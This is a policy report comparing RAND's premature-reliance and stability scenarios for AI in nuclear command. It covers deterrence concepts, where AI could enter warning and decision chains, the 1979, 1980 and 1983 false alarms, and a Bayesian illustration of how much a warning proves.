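# AI and the Risk of Nuclear War: Premature Reliance and Strategic Stability Compared

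## The two scenarios and the nuclear terms they rest on

Researchers in nuclear strategy, arms control and AI policy study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the risk of nuclear war. They study machines that could launch weapons by themselves, but also many other uses of AI. Nuclear-armed states can use it to detect missile attacks, search for one another's weapons and advise leaders in a crisis, and any of these uses could make war more or less likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never declared its arsenal.

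In April 2018, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy, described two scenarios in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). In the premature-reliance scenario, states rely on AI in nuclear matters before it is reliable enough, and its errors raise the risk of war. The paper's conclusion reports that some experts feared "new types of catastrophic mistakes" as states came to rely more on AI. States might feel pressure to use it before it was mature, an adversary might subvert it, or adversaries might overestimate its abilities and blunder as a result. This last case fits the label a little awkwardly, because the rival makes the mistake, not the state that owns the system.

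In Geist and Lohn's other outcome, the stability scenario, nuclear powers use AI in ways that reduce misperception and distrust, and the risk of war falls. Geist and Lohn wrote that the nuclear powers would first have to establish a form of strategic stability compatible with what AI makes possible. They also wrote that nobody could yet predict "which—if any—of these scenarios will come to pass."

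### The workshops behind the paper

Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, in which participants looked ahead to 2040. In Santa Monica, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, worked through four imagined futures: Russia with a clear lead in strategic arms, China at parity with Russia and the United States, Pakistan having used tactical nuclear weapons to turn back an Indian invasion, and a collapsing North Korea that lashed out at its neighbors. Nineteen people met in San Francisco; seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including representatives of the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

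The workshops are a weak basis for a forecast. The three groups included at most 50 people in total, and Geist and Lohn give no probabilities. They also caution that the AI engineers present probably cared more about safety than is typical in their field, so skeptics of AI's importance may have been underrepresented. The workshops do show what informed people found plausible and where they disagreed. Participants broadly agreed that AI could upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040, but they disagreed about how and why, and not simply along professional lines.

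Geist and Lohn concentrated on AI that outperforms people at many difficult tasks but still makes mistakes. They set aside the two extreme futures. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would make nuclear policy trivial by either saving or destroying humanity, and a long stall in research would leave the nuclear situation much as it was. They found three camps of opinion on the AI between these extremes.

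- **Complacents** doubted that even advanced AI could do the things that would upset the nuclear balance. They thought that data would be too scarce and that decoys would be too hard to tell from real launchers. Judging when to escalate seemed to them so broad a problem that a machine able to beat people at it would beat them at nearly everything. They expected little change beyond gains in efficiency and transparency.
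- **Alarmists** expected AI to make existing forces vulnerable or to upset the balance in some other grave way. Some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm, and some had personal experience of earlier attempts to write such algorithms, which had left them uneasy. They argued that a system that barely worked would frighten rivals and could then fail when its owner used it.
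- **Subversionists** started from how easily an adversary can fool a learning system, whether by hacking it, by corrupting the data it learns from or by altering its inputs in ways too small for a person to notice. A state that can fool an enemy's tracking system may regain confidence that its launchers would survive an attack. But a state that believes it can hide a first strike from the enemy's warning system may be tempted to try one.

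The three camps do not divide neatly between the two scenarios. Alarmists feared something close to premature reliance, Complacents expected neither outcome, and a Subversionist could expect either, depending on which side deceives the other. All three were arguing about how AI would affect an existing arrangement that has its own vocabulary.

### Retaliation and the means to prevent it

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from attacking a state or its allies by threatening to retaliate. During the Cold War, deterrence operated under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any all-out attack would bring a retaliatory strike and both societies would be destroyed. Geist and Lohn stress that MAD was a condition the superpowers found themselves in and both hoped to escape. Ronald Reagan looked to missile defense for a way out, and the Soviet Union built an elaborate civil defense program.

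MAD lasts only as long as each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect that ability mainly by hiding and moving their weapons. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable as warheads grew more accurate, so the major powers came to depend on submarines. Russia and China also rely heavily on mobile launchers for their intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

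Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons to limit or prevent retaliation. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that planners have never lost interest in it, even though under the logic of MAD they should not attempt it. Efforts to use AI for counterforce date back to at least the late 1980s. Geist and Lohn describe a US research project from that time, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, that sought to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for striking Soviet mobile missiles with crewed B-2 bombers.

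A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them after detecting the attack but before it lands, which is called launch under attack. NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says Russian missiles would take about thirty minutes to reach targets in the United States. Officers need part of that time to confirm that the attack is real, and crews need part of it to launch. The president has at most two or three minutes to weigh the options and cannot cancel the order afterwards.

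Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) include a 1968 Air Force history that favored firing on warning as an answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles. They also show how the option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that, under the time pressure, a president might fail to respond to a real attack or might order a nuclear response to a false warning.

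Experts disagree about whether the posture is worth those dangers. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, in War on the Rocks, argues that the posture protects the ICBM force and deters adversaries from seriously considering a first strike. *Launch Under Attack*, also in War on the Rocks, objects that sensors cannot establish whether the warheads on incoming missiles are armed, so the president would have to guess. The answer depends largely on how much of the arsenal would survive if the president waited.

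AI might make a false alarm less likely by improving early warning, the satellites, radars and analysis that detect a missile attack while it is under way. It might also help an enemy find hidden weapons, which would make waiting to launch look more dangerous. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that fear for second-strike credibility could push a state into launch under attack or launch on warning. Geist and Lohn thought something like this was already happening in Russia, which was reinvesting in large silo-based missiles. They attributed the change to worry about US threats to Russia's mobile launchers, and judged that it amounted to adopting launch under attack.

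### Strategic stability and its three kinds

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, escalate or race for arms. Other definitions exist, and the choice of definition affects which uses of AI count as stabilizing. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment study (2019), the United States and the Soviet Union defined it in 1990 as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports that people also use the term for the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and even for peaceful and harmonious relations in general.

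Acton prefers a narrow definition, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or perceives, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. An AI translation tool that helped diplomats get along would contribute to strategic stability in the broadest sense of the term, but it would meet Acton's definition only if it made one side less afraid of being struck first. This report uses a wider definition than Acton's that includes every strong incentive to strike first or escalate, whatever the motive, but excludes the general state of relations between governments.

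Geist and Lohn distinguish three kinds of strategic stability, which differ mainly in the span of time they cover.

- **First-strike stability** exists when no state can attack out of the blue without significant fear of a devastating retaliation. It depends largely on hardware, such as the hardness of silos, the accuracy of missiles and the quality of interceptors. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, concluded that the types of weapons and the way a state bases them matter more than the total number.
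- **Crisis stability** exists when a confrontation does not itself push leaders toward escalation. The strategist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how it fails: each side fears that the other is about to strike, and the fear becomes a reason to strike first. Acton adds that emotion, bad advice and poor communication matter here as much as hardware does, although Cold War analysts mostly modeled the hardware because they could put numbers on it.
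- **Arms-race stability** exists when no side has a military advantage that it could exploit, so that states feel little pressure to build more or different weapons. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited long-range force until early 1962, when he learned that Washington had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis. In Acton's account this discovery helped prompt him to send missiles to Cuba.

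A measure that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. Suppose a state arranges for any nuclear attack to trigger massive retaliation automatically. First-strike stability improves, because an attacker can no longer hope that the victim's leaders will hesitate or die before they give the order. But in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to show resolve, the same arrangement is what Geist and Lohn call "a recipe for disaster," because one false detection could start a war that nobody could stop. A claim that an AI system "improves stability" therefore means little unless its author specifies which kind.

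*Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) explains that a nuclear power has to assure its allies that it would fight for them and also reassure its adversaries that it will not attack unprovoked. These aims often conflict. Denis Healey, a former British defense minister, estimated that a five percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed ninety-five percent to feel safe. The large arsenal that the United States built to satisfy its allies alarmed Soviet leaders, who suspected preparations for a first strike. Any use of AI meant to reduce distrust has to address that suspicion.

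### Why the scenarios are not opposites

Geist and Lohn's examples show that unreliable AI does not always lead to the premature-reliance scenario, nor reliable AI to the stability scenario.

| | The AI works | The AI fails, or an adversary fools it |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of war falls** | A better warning system recognizes a phantom attack before officials act on it | Decoys defeat a tracking system, and the owner of the launchers regains confidence in its second strike |
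| **Risk of war rises** | A tracking system finds mobile launchers, and their owner fears a disarming attack | Officials believe a false warning, or an attacker thinks it can hide a first strike from the AI |

One system can also fit either scenario. An example is decision support, software that gives people assessments, forecasts or options but does not itself decide. Geist and Lohn's workshops discussed an AI adviser on escalation. A government that installs the adviser without understanding its limits is on the path to premature reliance. If the adviser has proved effective, it could reduce human error and the danger of miscalculation. The software might be identical in both cases, but the government would have tested it more or less well, and officials would give its advice more or less weight. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues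 that optimists and pessimists may each be right at different stages of a particular use. Participants in the RAND workshops likewise placed the greatest danger just after a new capability appears. Many scholars who warn about AI in nuclear command also recognize stabilizing effects in some contexts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

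Both scenarios could unfold at the same time, with two large powers using AI to understand each other better while a weaker one hands too much of its warning system to software. Horowitz expects governments that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI, and governments that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He treats this as a prediction that still needs evidence. The US case is consistent with it. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that for the Department of Defense, AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But competing priorities could explain this restraint as well as confidence could, and one country's restraint is weak evidence of what others will do.

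AI's effect on strategic stability also depends on which country uses it. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) observes that a dominant power may further undermine a weaker country's deterrent by improving its own nuclear forces with AI. If the weaker country makes the same improvement, it may restore mutual vulnerability and with it some stability.

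AI that works reliably can still increase the risk of nuclear war. Sethi (2026) identifies two ways military AI could endanger second-strike forces, by improving the intelligence that locates them and by improving the targeting of strikes against them. Both dangers grow as the AI improves. A threatened state may then keep its weapons on high alert in peacetime, which brings back the dangers of hasty decisions. Conventional weapons could also pose this threat. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a collection of essays that includes Horowitz's, raises the concern that an attacker using them might expect its victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons.

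How far AI can expose hidden forces is a separate question. A RAND calculation on mobile launchers suggests that finding them would be only part of the difficulty, and Geist and Lohn thought a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does. Geist has since argued that AI may do more for deception than for detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that keeps forces hidden and lets deterrence hold. If he is right, some of the most effective military AI would favor stability by making rivals know less about each other, whereas the stability scenario is usually associated with transparency.

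A government can bring about premature reliance on its own, whereas the stability scenario requires rivals to cooperate. Geist and Lohn thought stability would take a fortunate combination of technical, military and diplomatic measures. This difference is a reason for caution, but it does not make war the default outcome. Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. Political tension, lack of communication and poor signaling of intentions would matter at least as much.

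### What an assessor has to ask

For an analyst or official who must judge a particular use of AI, the label "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" comes last. The questions that lead up to it run in this order:

1. What does the AI do, and how close does its output come to a decision about nuclear weapons?
2. How reliable is it, given that no one has data from a real nuclear exchange to train or test it on?
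3. Do the people who use it trust it too much, too little or about as much as its performance warrants?
4. If it advises on escalation, what has comparable AI recommended in simulated crises?
5. How will rivals see the capability, including rivals who overestimate it?
6. Could the same technology give rivals grounds for trusting each other more, for instance by helping to verify a treaty?
7. What limits have governments accepted on its use, and can anyone check that they keep to them?
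8. In light of all this, which scenario does the use bring closer, and for which states?

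## Finding where AI enters nuclear decisions

US military doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though writers often confuse them. NC2 is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. NC3 is the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders exercise that authority. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, explains the difference in a 2025 article for the Arms Control Association and lists five functions of NC2: monitoring the situation, planning, deciding, directing the forces, and managing them, which covers training, upkeep and supply.

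AI could help with all five. In February 2026 a roundtable of more than 60 specialists added weapons research, communications and maintenance to the list, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The risks vary so much across these eight areas that judging "AI in NC3" as a single thing isn't useful.

### From sensor to launch order

Infrared satellites would first detect a long-range missile attack on the United States by the heat of the missiles' exhaust plumes, and ground-based radars would later track the objects in flight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes how data move from the detectors through signal processing and alert protocols to command centers and decision support.

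*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that detection is already semi-automated, but people still interpret the results. In 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The aim was to show operators fewer false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that point to a broken sensor.

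Data fusion combines the reports of different sensors into one picture. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who wrote a background essay for the roundtable, sees a benefit in fusing live sensor data with records of earlier launches, and suggests adding intelligence on how ready an adversary's nuclear forces are and where they are patrolling. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with that of the existing process. But he does not discuss the risk that adding intelligence could lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. An officer who doubts a warning might check it against intelligence that the software has already used to reach its assessment.

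Intelligence analysis starts long before any warning and shapes what leaders expect to see. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning for much of its first pass over satellite images, because there are too many for people to review. Much US nuclear and conventional targeting relies on those images, so Long concludes that the targeting part of planning already involves some AI.

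Planners turn targets into options for the president. They often use modeling tools for tasks such as routing bombers, and AI could help them draw up options outside existing plans, which the military calls adaptive planning. Long considers this one of the less risky functions, although options that arrive very fast could cause difficulties for the people choosing among them.

The president's decision aid is a binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book." Long imagines a tablet replacing it in stages. The tablet might first show the same pages, then link them to databases, then offer information the president seems to be looking for, and finally recommend courses of action. Each step is arguably reasonable but probably adds risk. A rule against using AI in the decision would be hard to apply because there is no obvious point at which the tablet stops being a reference book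 and becomes an adviser.

Once the president decides, the order travels to the forces by landline or radio as an Emergency Action Message. AI could help find a working route after an attack has damaged the network. An official quoted in The War Zone's *This is how the military wants AI to help control America's nuclear* argued that a human operator won't be able to tell which of many signal paths are safe, so "AI has to be part of that." The networks also need protection from hackers, and Scharre and Depp say US work on AI continues in NC3 cybersecurity.

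AI could also have a role after the launch order. If a missile failed at launch, software could work out whether another could cover its target and which targets that would leave uncovered. Long places software that can redesign an attack autonomously among the riskier uses, even if it needs authorization first. Delivery vehicles can also use AI for guidance. A ballistic missile needs little such guidance because its path is largely fixed soon after launch, but a vehicle that travels for hours or days out of contact with its operators may have to navigate on its own.

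### Why conventional systems count

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. Many conventional sensors, networks and platforms also feed into the nuclear enterprise, or could. Suppose an image-recognition model built for conventional targeting labels a group of trucks as missile launchers. An analyst enters the sighting in an intelligence summary, an officer uses a chatbot to shorten the summary for a briefing, and a commander hears about the launchers during a crisis. The commander's picture of the enemy has come partly from AI, even though nobody has put AI into NC3.

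In a 2025 article, Shanahan warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know when an error has spread from one system to another. The article cites no nuclear case in which this happened, so the warning is a reasoned judgment rather than a finding. It is also hard to test because, as Shanahan notes, no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise during a real crisis. In September 2026, in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons.

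### Three questions for sorting a use

If every system that might inform a nuclear decision counts, an assessor's list soon becomes unmanageable. Three questions help to rank what is on it:

- How near is the AI's output to a launch decision?
- How much time remains to correct an error?
- Can another source contradict the output, without relying on the same data or the same software?

When machine-learning tools sort satellite images for targeting in peacetime, analysts and planners handle the output before it reaches a war plan. They usually have months to find mistakes and can check the output against older images, other sensors or human sources, but the extra time helps only if they use it. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Long thinks AI may make errors of that kind less likely.

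An AI warning system that combines satellite and radar data to estimate whether a suspected attack is real scores very differently from the image tools. Its output goes almost directly to officers who have only minutes to advise the president. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so officers can check one against the other, but only if they can see the separate readings as well as the combined estimate. A policy that treated the two kinds of tool alike because both process sensor data would be far too strict with the image tools or far too lax with the warning system.

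An AI tool's role in nuclear decisions can change even if its software does not. In a crisis, image tools might search for mobile launchers hour by hour while commanders wait for the results. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes "firebreaks," which would bar an agency from moving a support tool into a higher-risk function without new review, testing and authorization.

An AI tool can also be far from its owner's launch order but close to causing a war. The two distances are easy to confuse, as the different uses of the phrase "left of launch" show. *Left of Launch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses it for AI applications that come well before any launch decision, in security, intelligence and warning, modeling, and logistics. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic in June 2026, uses it for stopping an enemy's missiles before they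 leave the ground, by sabotage, cyberattack or air strikes. The article argues that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and identify what to disable. Such a tool might be several steps from an American launch order but much closer to a Russian or Chinese one, if the rival mistook its use for the start of a disarming attack.

### What nuclear-armed states have adopted

Governments keep most details of nuclear command secret. The table distinguishes between what states have fielded, what officials or outside analysts describe as under way, and what remains unclear from public evidence.

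| State | Fielded | Announced or in development | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Semi-automated missile warning; machine learning for images used in targeting | Decision-support tools; AI for NC3 cybersecurity; software to fuse missile-threat data | The extent of AI in classified NC3 programs |
| Russia | Perimetr, which the Soviet Union deployed | Poseidon, an underwater nuclear drone | Perimetr's present condition; any AI in it; Poseidon's autonomy |
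| China | No confirmed use in nuclear command | AI for warships, threat evaluation and unmanned systems, at unclear stages | Whether these systems feed nuclear warning or targeting |

In 2024 US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal, said it was developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI to help leaders respond to complex and time-sensitive situations. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep AI subordinate to human authority. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke in August 2026 of integrating AI while the Pentagon replaces its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers and modernizes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

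These statements of intent do not establish that officers use any such tool in nuclear operations. The goal of speeding up decisions is also open to dispute. A panelist at the February roundtable argued that delay can calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy.

Perimetr, also known as Dead Hand, came closer to automated launch than any other system known to have existed. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer who operated the system. It followed rules its designers had written and did not learn from data. By contrast, Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* describes it as able to launch missiles automatically, and quotes Robert Work, a former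 US deputy defense secretary, saying "I believe it is operational."

Work's former post gives his opinion some weight, but his opinion does not establish what the system does today or whether it now contains AI. Schwartz and Horowitz treat automated Russian launch as only a possibility. Perimetr also shows that a state can delegate much of a launch decision without modern AI. A ban on machine learning in nuclear command would not have applied to Perimetr.

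Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Schwartz and Horowitz include underwater drones among the weapons Russia is developing to get around missile defenses. Radio signals penetrate seawater poorly, so operators might have little contact with Poseidon on a long voyage. Russia has not disclosed how much the drone would decide for itself. Navigating alone after a person has ordered an attack is very different from ordering one, but if operators could not reach the drone, they could not call it back when a crisis ended.

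For China, the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis that lists AI in warship management, large language models that evaluate threat patterns, and autonomous unmanned systems for surveillance and strike. Any of these might contribute to a nuclear decision by the indirect route Shanahan describes, but none is a nuclear command system. The center, part of the US Defense Department, complains that China declines to define limits, although China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

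Outsiders know much less about the other six states. Long suggests that Britain and France, like Russia, might gain from using AI in weapon design, because this use requires the kind of test data that older nuclear powers have. For India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, outsiders mostly have to infer likely adoption from conventional programs and security worries, and these inferences should be labeled as speculation. The American map may also fit these countries badly. Shanahan points out that no other nuclear state organizes its decisions exactly as the United States does, and he wrote in an earlier article that some separate nuclear from conventional systems even less clearly.

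### The Pentagon's request for missile-threat software

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI software that would combine scattered data on space and missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, issued the request under the title *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would take in live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, and classified intelligence reports. It would merge them into a continuously updated picture, distinguish objects that fly close together, and attribute events to particular actors or weapons.

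Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Alerts must carry confidence scores, and the output must show the reasoning behind it and the origin of its data. Operators would get visual displays, and automated command-and-control systems would get a direct machine-to-machine feed. The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts that can support an analyst who makes the decision, a person who only supervises the process, or a fully automated process.

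*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request for proposals to use AI in missile defense, not in authorizing nuclear launches. Missile defense operators have too few expensive interceptors and must decide quickly where to use them, so a few seconds matter much more to them than to a president deciding whether to retaliate. The Pentagon was still inviting proposals, with a deadline of September 24, so the system had not yet been fielded.

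An AI system that alerts missile-defense crews still belongs on an assessor's list, because officers who warn of a nuclear attack need much the same information as those crews. A false alert may lead a crew to waste one interceptor, but it would be far more dangerous if it reached officers judging whether a nuclear attack had begun. Output sent directly to other machines needs the closest scrutiny, since a machine could act on an alert before anyone had read its confidence score.

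### A back seat, or already under way

Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority in the Pentagon, which seems to conflict with several warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as areas that AI is already entering. Participants in the February roundtable likewise assumed that parts of NC3 already contain AI. Yet five months before the roundtable, Shanahan had written that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures.

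Some of this disagreement is about wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) dates automation and AI in nuclear systems back decades, and in that sense integration is not new. Shanahan's statement is harder to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, which Shanahan's own article quotes, unless "directly" excludes software that only advises.

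The Nuclear Threat Initiative draws its examples from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran. These examples are weak evidence about nuclear programs but better evidence about the systems around them. Scharre and Depp themselves report that the Pentagon used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in the Iran war, which are two of the main ways conventional AI can affect a nuclear decision. Nuclear commanders can therefore get more of their information from AI even while nuclear projects have a low priority. An official who counted only those projects would miss most of the change.

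The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI's role in NC3 will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support. Both can be close to the launch decision, and a suspected attack leaves little time to correct an error in either.

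## Testing whether an AI warning system can be relied on

A warning system can fail by missing a real attack or by reporting one that isn't happening. Making the system more sensitive to avoid missing attacks usually produces more false alarms. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are the best evidence of how such failures happen and how people catch them. None of the systems used machine learning, but the errors arose in the reading of sensor signals and in the software that turns those signals into a picture of an attack, both of which could now use AI.

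### Two kinds of sensor and thirty minutes

US officers check infrared satellite data against ground radar data. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, calls this "dual phenomenology" because the two sources are independent and rely on different physics. Something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out a minute-by-minute timeline of an attack by Russian land-based missiles. The table follows Blair (2019), *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*.

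| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missiles' hot plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
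| 17–22 | The president gives the order, and crews receive and authenticate it |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Blair gives the president about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command of nuclear forces reports an estimate of less than ten. Both are longer than NTI's two or three minutes. On any of these estimates, the first judgment of confidence comes before the radars have detected anything, so it depends on the satellites and whatever software interprets their data. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would leave even less time.

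Satellites also detect many things unrelated to an attack. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), investigated the warning system after the alarms of June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they counted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts from January 1979 through June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events went on to a "threat assessment conference," which brings in senior officers. In one of them, a radar had misidentified an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. No event had ever reached the final level, which includes the president.

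### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which handles missile warning for the US and Canada, showed a massive Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the official explanation, a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had got into the live warning display and that the computers had automatically passed it on to other command centers. NORAD's staff did not immediately recognize the warning as false.

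Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the sensors contradicted the display. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars detected none. Brown wrote that officers had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. But according to a National Security Archive headline, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown meant his memo to reassure.

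Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), press reports that a technician had loaded the wrong tape distorted what happened. Software for testing the computers had "inexplicably" moved its simulated attack into the regular display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

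### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show an attack too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

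The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater describe three clues that convinced the command posts within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were shown different attacks. Officers could see the first clue by comparing NORAD's version with the raw data from the satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, which went straight to every major command post as well as through NORAD.

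On June 6 NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the alarms of this period.

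### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's radars could give its leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning. To try to double that, the country added a new satellite system, Oko, to its command network in 1983. Shortly after midnight on September 26, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more, for a total of five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the center that checked such warnings, had to decide whether the launches were real.

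*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the probable cause. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally reduced glare from reflected sunlight. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, producing a flash much like a missile's plume. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections.

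When Petrov checked the warning, readings from other Oko satellites matched the first one, and the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, according to a case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute. The rating made him suspicious because he did not think the system could be that reliable in those conditions. Weather prevented a visual check, and no radar confirmed the launches. He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds at 50/50. Much of this comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, so the exact order of his reasoning is uncertain.

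In 1979 and 1980 computers produced false warnings while the sensors worked correctly, so officers who could see the sensor data quickly found the error. In 1983 the satellite sensor itself gave a false reading. More data from similar satellites did not reveal the mistake, and Petrov had to rely on radar and on his knowledge of how an attack would look. An AI system that gave officers only a combined estimate would make both kinds of error harder to catch.

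### How much an alarm proves

Petrov weighed the warning against how unlikely such an attack seemed. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, does the same with numbers. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system raises an alarm if an attack comes, and *f* the chance that it raises one on a day without an attack. Then:

probability that an alarm is real = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

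A hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of attacks. The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true daily chance of a nuclear attack.

| | Calm period: attack chance 1 in a million per day | Severe crisis: attack chance 1 in 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms on 1 day in 1,000** | An alarm is real about 0.1% of the time | About 50% |
| **False alarms on 1 day in 100,000** | About 9% | About 99% |

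The 50 percent figure is the easiest to check by counting. If attacks come on 100 of 100,000 days of severe crisis, the system detects 99 of them and raises about 100 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. About half of the roughly 200 alarms an officer would see are therefore real.

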